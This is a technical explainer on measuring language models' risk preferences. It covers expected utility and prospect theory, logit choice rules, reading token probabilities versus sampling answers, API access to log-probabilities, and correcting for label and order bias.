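# Token probabilities and sampled answers as data for estimating the risk preferences of language models

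## Utility curves, gambles and three ways to record a choice

The risk preferences of a language model are the patterns in how it chooses between sure and uncertain outcomes. Economists and psychologists have long estimated people's risk preferences by offering them choices between gambles and fitting a curve to what they choose. Researchers now run these experiments on models, partly for practical reasons. The trading platform Robinhood, for example, lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them, as Marks and Vollberg note in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026).

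Suppose a prompt offers a model two options: save 40 people for certain, or take a 50% chance of saving 100 people and otherwise save nobody. The second option is a gamble, meaning an option with an uncertain outcome but stated probabilities, and the two options together make up a menu. The gamble saves 50 people on average, ten more than the sure option. A model that picks the sure 40 gives up ten lives on average to be rid of the risk, and that is risk aversion. Picking the gamble is harder to interpret. The model may care only about averages, or it may dislike risk but not by ten lives' worth. (Some models refuse questions about lives, and most of the studies below use money instead. The arithmetic is the same.)

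### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

Expected utility theory gives each outcome a value, its utility, and values a gamble by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up. The usual choice of utility curve for this kind of work is a power function,

u(n) = n^a

where n is the number of lives saved or dollars won. The exponent a sets the curvature. With a = 1 the curve is a straight line, 100 lives are worth exactly twice as much as 50, and only averages matter. With a = 0.8 they are worth 1.74 times as much, and with a = 0.6 only 1.52 times. Values of a below 1 therefore mean risk aversion over gains: the upper half of the possible prize adds less than the lower half, so the gamble is worth less than its average.

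The certainty equivalent puts this in units that are easier to read. It is the sure amount exactly as good as the gamble. For a 50% chance of 100 it is the number c that solves c^a = 0.5 × 100^a, which gives

c = 100 × 0.5^(1/a)

or 50 people for a = 1, about 42 for a = 0.8 and about 31.5 for a = 0.6. The first two are above 40, so a model with either exponent should take the gamble. A model with a = 0.6 should take the sure option. The switch comes at about a = 0.76, and one clean answer to the menu places the model on one side of that line and does no more.

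To estimate a certainty equivalent more closely, a researcher varies the sure amount. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, did this with 25 graduate students. A computer showed each gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each of them. A second set of seven then covered the range where the student had switched, and the certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest rejected. Tversky and Kahneman stress that the students never named an amount themselves. A certainty equivalent is a quantity in the theory, and asking for it directly is only one way to estimate it.

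The median certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of $100 was $36, which gives an a of about 0.68 in the formula above. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of the exponent was 0.88, which makes the curve much straighter. The estimates differ because their theory includes a second function.

### Why curvature and probability weighting get mixed up

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in *Prospect Theory* (1979), changes expected utility in two places. It attaches value to gains and losses instead of to final wealth, and it replaces probabilities with decision weights. In the 1992 version the value function for gains is the same power curve, x^a. For losses it is −λ(−x)^b, where λ measures how much heavier a loss weighs than an equal gain (the median was 2.25). The weighting function for gains is

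w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With the median γ of 0.61, people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. A 50% chance counts as about 42%.

With probability weighting, the certainty equivalent of the gamble is 100 × w(0.5)^(1/a). If a = 0.88 and w(0.5) = 0.42, this is about $37, close to the $36 in the data. A researcher who omits the weighting function and fits only the power curve to $37 will report a = 0.70. Another could fit it equally well with a straight-line utility function and a weight of 0.37. If every menu offers a choice between a sure amount and a 50% chance of one prize, more data will not distinguish the three models, because under each, the certainty equivalent is the same fraction of the prize, whatever its size. Such a study measures risk attitude at even odds, and calling the result "curvature" assumes that w(0.5) = 0.5.

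Varying the probability helps only partly. Wilcox explains in *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents* (2016) that, with one popular two-parameter weighting function, gambles with a single prize identify only the product of the curvature parameter and one of the weighting parameters, whatever mix of probabilities is used. Estimating the two parameters separately requires gambles with two non-zero prizes. Drichoutis and Lusk use such gambles in *What can multiple price lists really tell us about risk preferences?* (2016). Both options in their list of choices are 50:50 gambles between two positive prizes, and only the prizes change from row to row. Under the 1979 theory, w(0.5) multiplies every term and cancels out. It does not cancel against a sure amount, because certainty carries full weight, and it cancels only partly under the 1992 theory, where an outcome's weight depends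 on its rank. Drichoutis and Lusk conclude that their list is probably better at recovering the utility curve, while the much more common Holt and Laury list, which varies the probabilities, is probably better at recovering the weighting function.

Wilcox's main result is that random variation in a person's utility curve can look like probability weighting when their certainty equivalents are averaged. For example, suppose a person weights probabilities correctly, but their utility exponent is 0.5 two-thirds of the time and 2 the rest, so it averages 1. Their average certainty equivalent is then about 7.6% of the prize for a 5% chance of winning it, and about 93% for a 95% chance. That looks just like overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones. Wilcox was writing about people, but a model that gives a different amount each time it answers the same question can be misread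 in the same way if its answers are averaged.

### From utilities to choice probabilities

So far the chooser always takes the better option. Real data are noisier, and nearly all the studies of language models allow for that with the logit choice rule:

P(option 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × utility difference))

The utility difference is the expected utility of option 1 minus that of option 2. The scale k sets how strongly choices respond to this difference. At k = 0 both options are equally likely to be chosen, and at very high k the option with the higher expected utility is chosen almost every time. Changing k never changes which option has the higher expected utility, but changing a can.

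The table gives the probability of choosing the gamble over saving 40 people for certain, with utility rescaled so that saving all 100 has a utility of 1. Without rescaling, utility differences grow with a, so values of k cannot be compared across exponents.

| | a = 1 | a = 0.8 | a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5 | 62% | 52% | 40% |
| k = 20 | 88% | 60% | 18% |
| k = 100 | over 99.9% | 88% | under 0.1% |

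The figure 88% appears twice. A fairly noisy model with no risk aversion and a sharper one with a = 0.8 treat this menu alike, so an option chosen 88% of the time does not by itself reveal the curvature. A second menu does: raise the sure amount to 50, and the first model becomes indifferent while the second almost always takes the sure option. Across a series of menus, the sure amount at which the model is evenly split pins down a, and the steepness of the change around that point pins down k. (How to fit the two together is a matter for later.)

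In Buchanan and Foster's (2026) estimates, from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, scales differ far more between models than risk attitudes do. They gave twelve models choices between portfolios with a stated average return and standard deviation. Their measure of risk aversion varied by a factor of nearly four across the models, while the scale varied by a factor of almost forty, from 0.039 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

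*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) leaves the scale k out of the choice rule, which amounts to fixing it at 1. Its estimated exponents mostly fall between 0.4 and 0.6. These values may partly reflect real risk aversion, but with k fixed, the exponent also has to account for how decisive the model is, because a lower exponent shrinks the utility differences and so makes the predicted choices noisier. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) avoids this by fitting curvature, weighting and decisiveness as separate parameters, with one decisiveness parameter for gains and another for losses.

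The power curve has its own problem here, which is partly why Buchanan and Foster use a different utility function. As a approaches zero, n^a approaches 1 for every positive n, so the utility difference between two options with only positive outcomes approaches zero. The rule then predicts that an extremely risk-averse chooser will pick either option with equal probability, when such a chooser should always take the safe one. The 40-or-100 menu doesn't have this problem because one of its outcomes is zero.

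### Where the probabilities come from

A language model writes text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, with each token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its logit and T is the temperature. The model then draws the next token at random from these probabilities. At T = 1, they are the model's unadjusted probabilities. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and as T approaches zero, the top-scoring token's probability approaches 1.

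If the options are labelled A and B, the log-odds of A against B are (z_A − z_B)/T, because everything else in the softmax cancels. This has the same form as the logit choice rule, with the gap between the two logits in place of k times the utility difference. Buchanan and Foster build on this match. In their account, economists have to infer a person's utility index from many choices, but can read a model's index directly from its logits if those are available. Halving T doubles the log-odds, just as doubling k would, and does not change a. If a model picks a gamble 60% of the time at T = 1, it will pick it 69% of the time at T = 0.5 and 98% at T = 0.1.

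The claim that the logits contain a utility is a testable assumption. The softmax identity is no evidence for it, because the identity holds for any logits. When Buchanan and Foster offered the same portfolio under both labels, the log-odds should have been zero, but Gemma 4 31B put essentially all of its probability on one label. This is order bias, a tendency to favour a label or position regardless of the option it carries, and it affects the log-odds unless the researcher removes it.

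### The same menu, recorded three ways

A hypothetical model has a = 0.8, k = 20 and no order bias. Its prompt labels the sure 40 as A and the gamble as B.

The first way to record the model's choice is to read the token probabilities at the point where the answer should come. Buchanan and Foster end their prompt with the words "I choose Option", so that the next token is the label. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.38 and B 0.57, with the remaining 0.05 spread over other tokens. Dividing the two label probabilities by their total of 0.95 gives 40% for A and 60% for B, or log-odds of about 0.4 in favour of B, the gamble. This takes one pass through the model, and repeating it would give the same result apart from small numerical differences.

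The second way is to sample the model's answer repeatedly, say 20 times at temperature 1, and count the choices. If 12 answers choose the gamble and 8 the sure option, the answer frequency is 60%. Another 20 answers might easily split 10 to 10 or 14 to 6. At a temperature near zero, all 20 would choose the gamble, so the count would show which option the model prefers but not how strongly. Ge and colleagues sampled each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and excluded answers with no valid choice from the rate. Sampling works with any model that produces text, and it lets the model write out reasoning before it chooses. The frequency then describes choices made after reasoning, unlike the first-token probability.

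The third way is to ask for a number. The prompt drops the sure option and asks how many people saved for certain would be exactly as good as a 50% chance of saving 100. If the model writes 42, the certainty equivalent formula gives a = 0.8 directly, without needing k. If it writes 50, a is 1. But it may write 50 only because it multiplied 100 by 0.5, and it might still choose a sure 45 over the gamble. *Artificial Finance* (2025) instead asks models for the most they would pay to play a lottery, which is close to a certainty equivalent but not identical. A player who pays $30 and wins nothing has lost $30, so the answer also depends on how heavily the model weighs losses.

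A stated number can also be a probability. One prompt in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) asks for a preference as a percentage, from 0% for complete preference for option B to 100% for complete preference for option A. The model writes this percentage as text, so an answer of "60%" need not match a softmax probability of 0.60 for option A.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, used all three kinds of data on a single model, Google's Gemma-2-9B. They sampled 3,000 choices at temperature 1 between gambles over $0, $50 and $100, and asked the model to state certainty equivalents for the same range of gambles. In a later test, they used the rescaled probabilities of "A" and "B". The preferences they mapped from choices varied smoothly from gamble to gamble, while the map from stated amounts was much coarser.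 They did not fit a utility curve to either set of data, so the comparison does not show how much the exponents would have differed.

Marks and Vollberg give exponents for ratings of feelings rather than choices. They asked models to rate how gains and losses between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When each amount came in its own prompt, the ratings of two models they studied closely, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, had exponents of roughly 0.16 to 0.20. A utility curve with an exponent of 0.2 would make saving four people for certain better than a 50% chance of saving 100. Yet both models took a gamble over the same sums of money at least 94% of the time when it had the higher average payoff. When the models rated all the amounts together in one prompt, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98.

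## Which models reveal their token probabilities

Researchers can get token probabilities by running a model themselves or from a provider that shares them. Meta, Google, Alibaba and others publish the weights (learned parameters) of some of their models, and anyone who runs such an open-weight model can record the logit of every token in its vocabulary. Most commercial models run only on the provider's servers, and researchers access them through an API. Some APIs return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of token probabilities, for a handful of the most likely tokens, while others return only text.

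Log-probabilities work as well as logits for comparing two options at temperature 1, because the softmax's normalizing term cancels out of the log-odds. However, the log-odds can't be calculated exactly if one of the options is missing from the returned list.

### Access as of December 2026

The table draws on the late November 2026 version of *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, and on the settings used earlier that year by Buchanan and Foster and by Wasson, Song and colleagues. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rank moral violations consistently.

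| Model | What a researcher can record | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Gemma, Qwen and other open-weight models | All logits | The researcher runs the model | Buchanan and Foster |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Top log-probabilities | Reasoning effort "none" | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Text | Reasoning cannot be turned off | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2 | Top 5 log-probabilities | Reasoning off | Wasson and colleagues |
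| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top 20 log-probabilities | Thinking budget of 0 | Wasson and colleagues |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Top 8 log-probabilities | Non-reasoning version | Wasson and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Top 5 log-probabilities | Non-thinking mode | Wasson and colleagues |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Text | | Buchanan and Foster |

The numbers 5, 8 and 20 are how many alternative tokens Wasson and colleagues requested, but a provider's maximum may be higher. OpenAI's interface has accepted requests for up to 20. DeepSeek V3.2 also has open weights, so a researcher with enough hardware could read all its logits.

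Reasoning effort is OpenAI's setting for how much reasoning text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability, temperature and top-p settings from their requests at any level other than "none" (top-p restricts sampling to the most likely tokens). A researcher can still ask GPT-6 Astra the same question 20 times and count the answers, but cannot set the temperature to 1.

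The guide does not cover OpenAI's newest models, announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Their direct predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, return only text, so it is safer to expect the same of the new models and check with one test request. The same check is needed for Claude and Gemini models released after the first half of 2026, when both research teams ran their queries.

A test request should use the same settings as the study. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that both models returned log-probabilities until they turned on structured outputs, a feature that forces answers into a fixed format. The list then came back empty. Users in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, found that whether they got log-probabilities depended on the model and on how many alternatives they requested. Google's interfaces have also differed.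 In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reports an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through the interface Google built to accept OpenAI-style requests. These are individual reports about older models, and the faults may be gone, but an hour of testing is much less work than redesigning a study.

### Conflicting accounts of OpenAI's interface

OpenAI has made log-probabilities available for at least two of its models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2025) read them from GPT-4o by switching on one setting in the request, across 16,000 runs of a study in which the model chose between brands of diapers at different prices. Wasson and colleagues read them from GPT-5.2 between January and April 2026, and OpenAI's guide still described the setting that November. Buchanan and Foster, whose work came after Sun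 and Zhang's, write that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic exposes log-probabilities, so they sampled 20 answers to each estimation prompt from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Other evidence supports Buchanan and Foster's statement about Anthropic. Wasson and colleagues left Claude out of their study because its interface gives no token probabilities. But Buchanan and Foster's statement about OpenAI is too broad. OpenAI may have withdrawn token probabilities from GPT-4o by June 2026, when Buchanan and Foster ran their study, but it had not withdrawn them from all its models.

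Access to token probabilities depends more on the model and its reasoning setting than on the company. According to a user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI had offered no log-probabilities for any reasoning model since its first, o1-preview, and the original GPT-5 had none either. GPT-5.2 can return them because it can answer without reasoning, and OpenAI lists "none" as its default reasoning effort. People who tried different versions of GPT-5 could therefore disagree about whether OpenAI provides log-probabilities.

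### When an option is missing from the list

Take the earlier menu, where A saves 40 people for certain and B is a 50% chance of saving 100. Suppose a commercial interface returns these five tokens, with the log-probabilities already converted to probabilities:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| B | 0.99800 |
| Option | 0.00120 |
| I | 0.00046 |
| The | 0.00020 |
| Both | 0.00010 |

A is not among the five tokens listed. Its probability can't be above 0.00010, or it would have taken the place of "Both", so the log-odds of B against A are at least ln(0.998/0.0001), which is 9.2. The five probabilities add up to 0.99996, which leaves 0.00004 for all other tokens and raises the lower bound slightly, to 10.1. There is no upper bound, so the true value could be 11 or 25.

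How much a missing label matters depends on the analysis. The option probability of B lies between 99.99% and 100%, which is precise enough for almost any use of probabilities. Two of the three consistency tests that Wasson and colleagues ran depend only on whether each probability reaches 50% or 90%, so a missing label would not affect them. The third uses the probabilities themselves, so even this small uncertainty could matter in a borderline case. The problem is bigger for a researcher who fits a utility curve to log-odds, because fitting the curve requires the log-odds for this menu and only a lower bound is known.

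This problem is common with decisive models. Suppose a model has a = 0.8 and a scale of k = 100, and the list always omits the less likely label once the log-odds between the two labels exceed about 9.2. Both labels then appear only when the sure amount is between about 33 and 52 people. With k = 20, both would still appear with a sure amount as low as about two people.

Dropping these menus discards the model's clearest choices. Entering 9.2 as the exact value makes the model look less decisive than it is, which lowers the fitted scale. It is better to fit the log-odds as "at least 9.2", as statisticians do with the survival times of patients who are still alive when a medical study ends. It also helps to request the longest list available and use the same length for every model. A list of five cuts off earlier than a list of 20, so unequal lists can make two identical models appear to differ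 in decisiveness.

One label can be missing even when the two labels' total probability is high. In the example above, B alone holds 0.998, and A is missing. Wasson and colleagues report that the labels together held an average of 0.9999 of the probability for GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, and 0.989 for Gemini. These averages show that very little probability went to other tokens, but a label could still have been missing.

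### Why identical calls can return different numbers

Wasson and colleagues write that an identical prompt returns identical token probabilities on every trial, because the researcher reads them before any sampling takes place. This is right in principle, but it can fail for models on a provider's servers. Sun and Zhang found that GPT-4o's option probabilities varied between runs of the same prompt, even at temperature 0. They suspected that the internal workings of OpenAI's interface were the cause but did not investigate.

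One likely cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs billions of additions for each token. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so other customers' traffic can slightly alter a researcher's log-probabilities. Some models also send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network, which changes the result more. Log-probabilities may also vary because the provider runs the same model on several kinds of hardware or updates it without changing its name.

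Sun and Zhang's method can magnify small differences caused by rounding. GPT-4o usually began its answer with words such as "I would choose", and they read the probabilities later, where a brand name appeared. If rounding changes one of the opening words, the probabilities they read depend on different preceding text. Reading the probabilities of the first token avoids this.

Running the model locally removes the effect of other customers' requests but not the rounding. Many researchers run open-weight models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If both labels have logits in that range, true log-odds of 0.4 will come out as either 0.375 or 0.5, giving an option probability of 59% or 62%. That error is small compared with the standard error of about 11 percentage points from 20 sampled answers. It matters more for a model that responds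 weakly to utility. With the scale of 0.039 that Buchanan and Foster estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, one unit of utility moves the log-odds by less than a third of a rounding step. When they fine-tuned that model (trained it further) to be almost risk-neutral, their first training target was too small in logit terms to be distinguished from rounding noise, so they had to choose a larger scale.

Because the causes are hard to tell apart afterwards, a study should record enough to narrow them down:

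- the exact model identifier and the dates of the queries
- the host and the interface, and for a local run the hardware, software version and number format
- the reasoning setting, temperature, top-p and any forced output format
- the number of alternatives requested, and the complete list that came back

A model's identifier doesn't always establish which model answered. Buchanan and Foster used "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", a dated version that another team can request by name. For Google's model they used "gemini-flash-lite-latest", which they list as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but a "latest" name can point to a different model a few months later. Sometimes there is no dated version to choose. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the default version as "gpt-6-astra", with no date, so the query dates have to stand in for a version number.

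Temperature belongs on the list even when no answers are sampled. Wasson and colleagues set it to 1 for every commercial model so that the log-probabilities they received would match the model's unadjusted probabilities. Repeating a few dozen of the prompts on different days is also worthwhile, because the spread of the results measures the variation, whatever its cause.

### Comparing models with different access

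Buchanan and Foster estimated the risk preferences of seven open-weight models from their logits and of five commercial models from sampled answers. No model in their main estimates has both kinds of data. A difference between Llama and Claude may therefore reflect the models, the measures or both.

Buchanan and Foster also prompted the two groups differently. They put the words "I choose Option" at the start of the model's own reply for the open-weight models, and at the end of the user's message for the commercial ones. They gave the open-weight models 680 estimation menus and the commercial models 400, and also showed each menu with the labels swapped. Llama 3.1 70B scores 0.758 and Claude 4.5 Haiku 0.970 on "completeness", which is meant to capture whether a model keeps to the options offered, but the two scores measure different things. Llama's is the average probability on the label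 tokens, while Claude's is the share of sampled answers that the researchers could read as a valid label.

Sampling also obscures differences that are visible in the logits. A model with log-odds of 5 for an answer gives that answer in all 20 samples about 87% of the time, while a model with log-odds of 9 does so more than 99% of the time. On a single menu, 20 samples can barely distinguish the two models.

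With fairly little extra work, a researcher can also sample 20 answers per menu from each open-weight model, using the same prompt, menus and fitting method as for the commercial models. The sampled results are then comparable across all the models. If the researcher also reads the logits from that prompt, the difference between a model's two fits shows the effect of using logits instead of sampled answers. Buchanan and Foster could have made a similar check on Gemini, because they read its log-probabilities for some of their consistency tests but estimated its risk aversion from samples.

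Leaving out models that return only text, as Wasson and colleagues did with Claude, keeps the measure uniform but narrows the sample. All five of their models ran without reasoning, and a study with the same rule today would have to exclude GPT-6 Astra. Its results would describe how models answer immediately, which may not be how the most capable ones behave in use. A researcher could include GPT-6 Astra by sampling its answers, but comparing them with first-token probabilities from Gemma would again mix two measures. It would also compare a model that has reasoned with one that has not, and the researcher could control only Gemma's temperature.

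## Turning answer tokens into an option probability

A researcher who can read token probabilities still has to decide which tokens count as choosing the gamble and where in the reply to look for them. Buchanan and Foster's paper is a useful running example because it includes figures for most of the steps.

They tested twelve models, all without reasoning. Seven have open weights: Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and 14B. The other five are GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

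A typical menu offers two portfolios, such as option A with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and option B with 12% and 20%. Expected returns range from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, which makes 170 portfolios and 14,365 possible pairs. For the risk estimates, the researchers removed every pair in which one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. An algorithm then picked 680 of the remaining pairs so that differences in return could be told apart from differences in risk. The prompt asks the model to answer only A or B, then gives the cue "I choose Option". Every menu also has a version with the portfolios swapped.

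### Choosing labels and fixing where the answer begins

The labels should be single tokens, so that one reading covers the whole answer. The capital letters A and B are single tokens in all twelve models, and Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they used randomly chosen tokens instead. However, "A" is also an English word. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that opens "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token reading would record as a choice of A. Digits avoid this problem, but when the menu is full of amounts and percentages, a reply that opens with a digit may be quoting an amount.

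The researcher also has to read the token where the answer begins, and chat models often write something else first. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found that Llama 2 always opened with a space token and that Gemma usually repeated the word "Answer:", so they also tried reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. Prefilling the opening words of the reply is simpler. Buchanan and Foster did this by starting the open-weight models' replies with "I choose Option".

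Cappelletti and colleagues measured how much a prefill helps on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. Without a prefill, Llama 3.1 8B's most likely first token was a valid label on 9.5% of questions. With the prefill "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", the share rose to 99.3%. For Microsoft's Phi-4 it rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%, although the same prefill brought Phi-4 to 88% and 93% on two other sets of questions. A prefill that works for one model and one kind of question may fail for another, so researchers need to test it on their own study's menus.

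Rescaling the label probabilities does not make them informative if the model was not set up to answer with a label. Cappelletti and colleagues also scored the models by comparing only the probabilities of the four labels. On that measure, Gemma 2 9B answered 33.9% of the MMLU questions correctly, against 25% for guessing. With the prefill it answered 72.1% correctly, and with an added instruction to reply only with a label, 70.2%. The model could answer most of the questions, but without the prefill or the instruction, its label probabilities carried little information about its answers. Researchers can detect this problem on an exam from the low score, but a risk study has no correct answers, so the same fault would look like weak or erratic preferences.

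### Adding up the variants of each label

Most vocabularies contain several tokens for the same letter. "A" and " A", with a space in front, are different tokens, and so are the lower-case forms. The probability of a label is the sum over its variants. In the earlier menu, where A saves 40 people for certain and B is a 50% chance of saving 100, the next-token probabilities might be:

| Token | Probability |
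|---|---|
| " A" | 0.30 |
| "A" | 0.05 |
| " a" | 0.03 |
| " B" | 0.52 |
| "B" | 0.05 |
| All others | 0.05 |

Label A gets 0.38 and label B 0.57, so the option probability of the gamble is 60% and the log-odds in its favour are 0.4. Reading only " A" and " B" would give 63% and 0.55. A researcher working from logits can't simply add them. The combined logit of a label at temperature 1 is

z = ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

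with one term for each variant.

Buchanan and Foster count every token that matches the option's letter after removing spaces and ignoring case. For Llama 3.1, that means seven tokens for A and eight for B. Because case is ignored, the tokens for A include " a", which is also the English article, and B has no equivalent. This should matter little after "I choose Option", where an article would be odd. After a cue such as "I would choose", the article is a natural next word, and counting it would inflate the probability of A.

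The option probabilities also depend on whether the prompt ends with a space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared two conventions on 15 open-weight models. The prompt either ends with "Answer:" and the researcher reads the probability of " A", or it ends with a space after the colon and the researcher reads the probability of "A". The first convention gave every model higher accuracy on MMLU, by at most about 2.5 percentage points, and the switch changed which model ranked first. On another test, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points. Because the two prompts differ by a token, the model's entire next-token distribution differs, and adding up answer variants afterwards cannot correct for this. It is safer to end the prompt without a space, as in "I choose Option".

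### Recording the probability outside the menu

Before rescaling, the researcher should record the labels' total probability. In Buchanan and Foster's study, this total was over 99.9% for Gemma 4, Ministral and both Qwen models, 99.6% for Gemma 2 and 90.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 70B had a completeness score of 0.758, so about a quarter of its probability went to tokens that name neither portfolio.

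Rescaling the two labels' probabilities to sum to 100% hides how much probability is on other tokens, because the log-odds depend only on the ratio between the labels. In effect, it assumes that replies starting with other tokens would split between the options in the same proportions. Suppose the labels hold 75.8% of the probability and the rescaled figure for the gamble is 60%. Then the gamble's label has 45.5%, the sure option's has 30.3%, and other tokens have 24.2%. If all the other replies chose the sure option, the gamble's true share would be 45.5%. If they all chose the gamble, it would be 69.7%, so the model might prefer either option.

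Listing the most likely tokens outside the menu usually narrows this down. Buchanan and Foster mention that some models put formatting marks such as asterisks in front of the label. In that case one further reading recovers the missing part:

P(A) = P(A first) + P(asterisks first) × P(A after the asterisks)

and likewise for B. If the other tokens open refusals or requests for more information, their probability belongs to neither option and the study should report it separately.

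Researchers could also drop menus where too much probability falls outside the options, but this changes the sample. After filtering for readable and on-menu answers, Buchanan and Foster list 200 of the 680 estimation menus for Llama 3.1 8B and all 680 for the 70B model, even though the 70B model had more probability outside the options. The filters alone therefore don't explain the 8B model's smaller sample. The two models' estimates rest on different sets of menus, which matters when comparing them.

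### Scoring complete answers

When a label takes more than one token, the researcher can score the complete answer. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, did this in several of their experiments on whether text with no bearing on a decision can still change it. They computed the probability of the strings "(A)" and "(B)", which take three tokens in Gemma 4 and two in the other four open-weight models they tested. With three tokens the calculation is

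ln P("(A)") = ln P("(") + ln P("A" after "(") + ln P(")" after "(A")

They then converted both totals back to probabilities and rescaled them to sum to 1.

Suppose a model opens its answer with a bracket 10% of the time. After the bracket, it gives A with probability 0.40 and B with probability 0.60, and it closes the bracket with probability 0.98 after A and 0.90 after B. The complete answers then have probabilities of 0.039 and 0.054, which gives B 58% after rescaling. Scoring only the label after the bracket would give B 60%, and the two-point gap comes entirely from the closing bracket. The probability of the opening bracket cancels out, so B would still get 58% if the model almost never opened with one. Complete-answer scoring therefore also needs a record of the total before rescaling, which here is only 9%.

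The method allows labels such as "(A)" or "Option 1", but it requires access to the model's probabilities for text the researcher supplies. Zheng and colleagues used it only on open-weight models, and sampled answers from the three commercial models instead. The method works badly on the full wording of the options. Each extra token multiplies the total by another probability below 1, so a long or unusual description can score lower than a short one even if the model prefers the option it describes. With single-token labels, reading the first-token probabilities is simpler and loses no information.

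Whatever the method, the answer strings should match the labels in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues always used "(A)" and "(B)" as answers, even when the prompt labelled the options A and B. In one experiment, models read accounts of failures elsewhere before making an everyday organisational decision. When the models were also instructed to answer only with a label, those accounts reduced the share of less cautious choices by 16 percentage points with bare letters and by 24 points with bracketed letters. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

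### Removing order bias

An option probability obtained this way still includes order bias. When Buchanan and Foster paired each of the 170 portfolios with itself, Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, averaging about 58 to 42, while Llama 3.1 70B averaged about 87 to 13.

The standard correction shows each menu twice, with the options swapped, and assumes that bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of A over B:

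original order: preference + bias

swapped order: −preference + bias

The preference, meaning the log-odds in favour of the option originally labelled A, is half the difference between the two readings, and the bias is half their sum. If the log-odds of label A over label B are +2.5 in the original order and +0.5 after the swap, the preference is (2.5 − 0.5)/2 = 1.0 and the bias is (2.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.5. The corrected probability of the option originally labelled A is 73%.

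The uncorrected readings would have been hard to interpret because the model gives label A 92% in the first order and 62% in the second. At temperature zero it would pick A both times, which means a different option each time. Zheng and colleagues average the two orders as probabilities, which gives the first option 65% here, while averaging log-odds gives 73%. A later section covers how this difference affects a fitted curve.

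Label A always comes first in this design, so the correction removes any bias toward the letter A together with any bias toward the first position. It can't separate the two, but that doesn't matter for estimating risk preferences.

Leaving the bias in can badly distort the estimated curvature. For example, the model with a = 0.8 and k = 20 is indifferent between the gamble and about 42 people saved for certain. With a bias of 1.5 towards label A, it switches at about 34 people if the sure option is always A, and at about 50 if the gamble is always A. A researcher who trusts these figures will report a = 0.65 in the first case and a = 1.0, which means no risk aversion, in the second.

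### When order decides the choice

Order decides a choice when the model favours the same label both before and after the swap. In the equations above, that happens exactly when the bias is larger than the preference. Buchanan and Foster counted how often it happened in 1,260 pairs of presentations of each of three kinds, 180 for each open-weight model:

- When one portfolio had the higher return and the lower risk, order never decided the choice. The corrected preference averaged 6.1 in log-odds.
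- When the higher return came with higher risk, order decided 14% of pairs, and the preference averaged 4.2.
- When the portfolios were about equally good by the model's own estimated utility, order decided 42%, and the preference averaged 1.8.

Buchanan and Foster write in their main text that order bias appears only when the two portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequence. These results from their appendix contradict that. If the order changes which portfolio a model picks in one trade-off out of seven, it also changes the user's investment in those cases.

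The trade-off menus are also the ones a risk estimate depends on. When one portfolio is better on both counts, a slightly risk-averse model and a very risk-averse one choose alike, so Buchanan and Foster left such menus out of their estimation set. Menus near the switching point locate the curvature most precisely, but the preference there is close to zero, so even a small bias can outweigh it. Avoiding these menus would protect the choices from bias but throw away most of the information about a.

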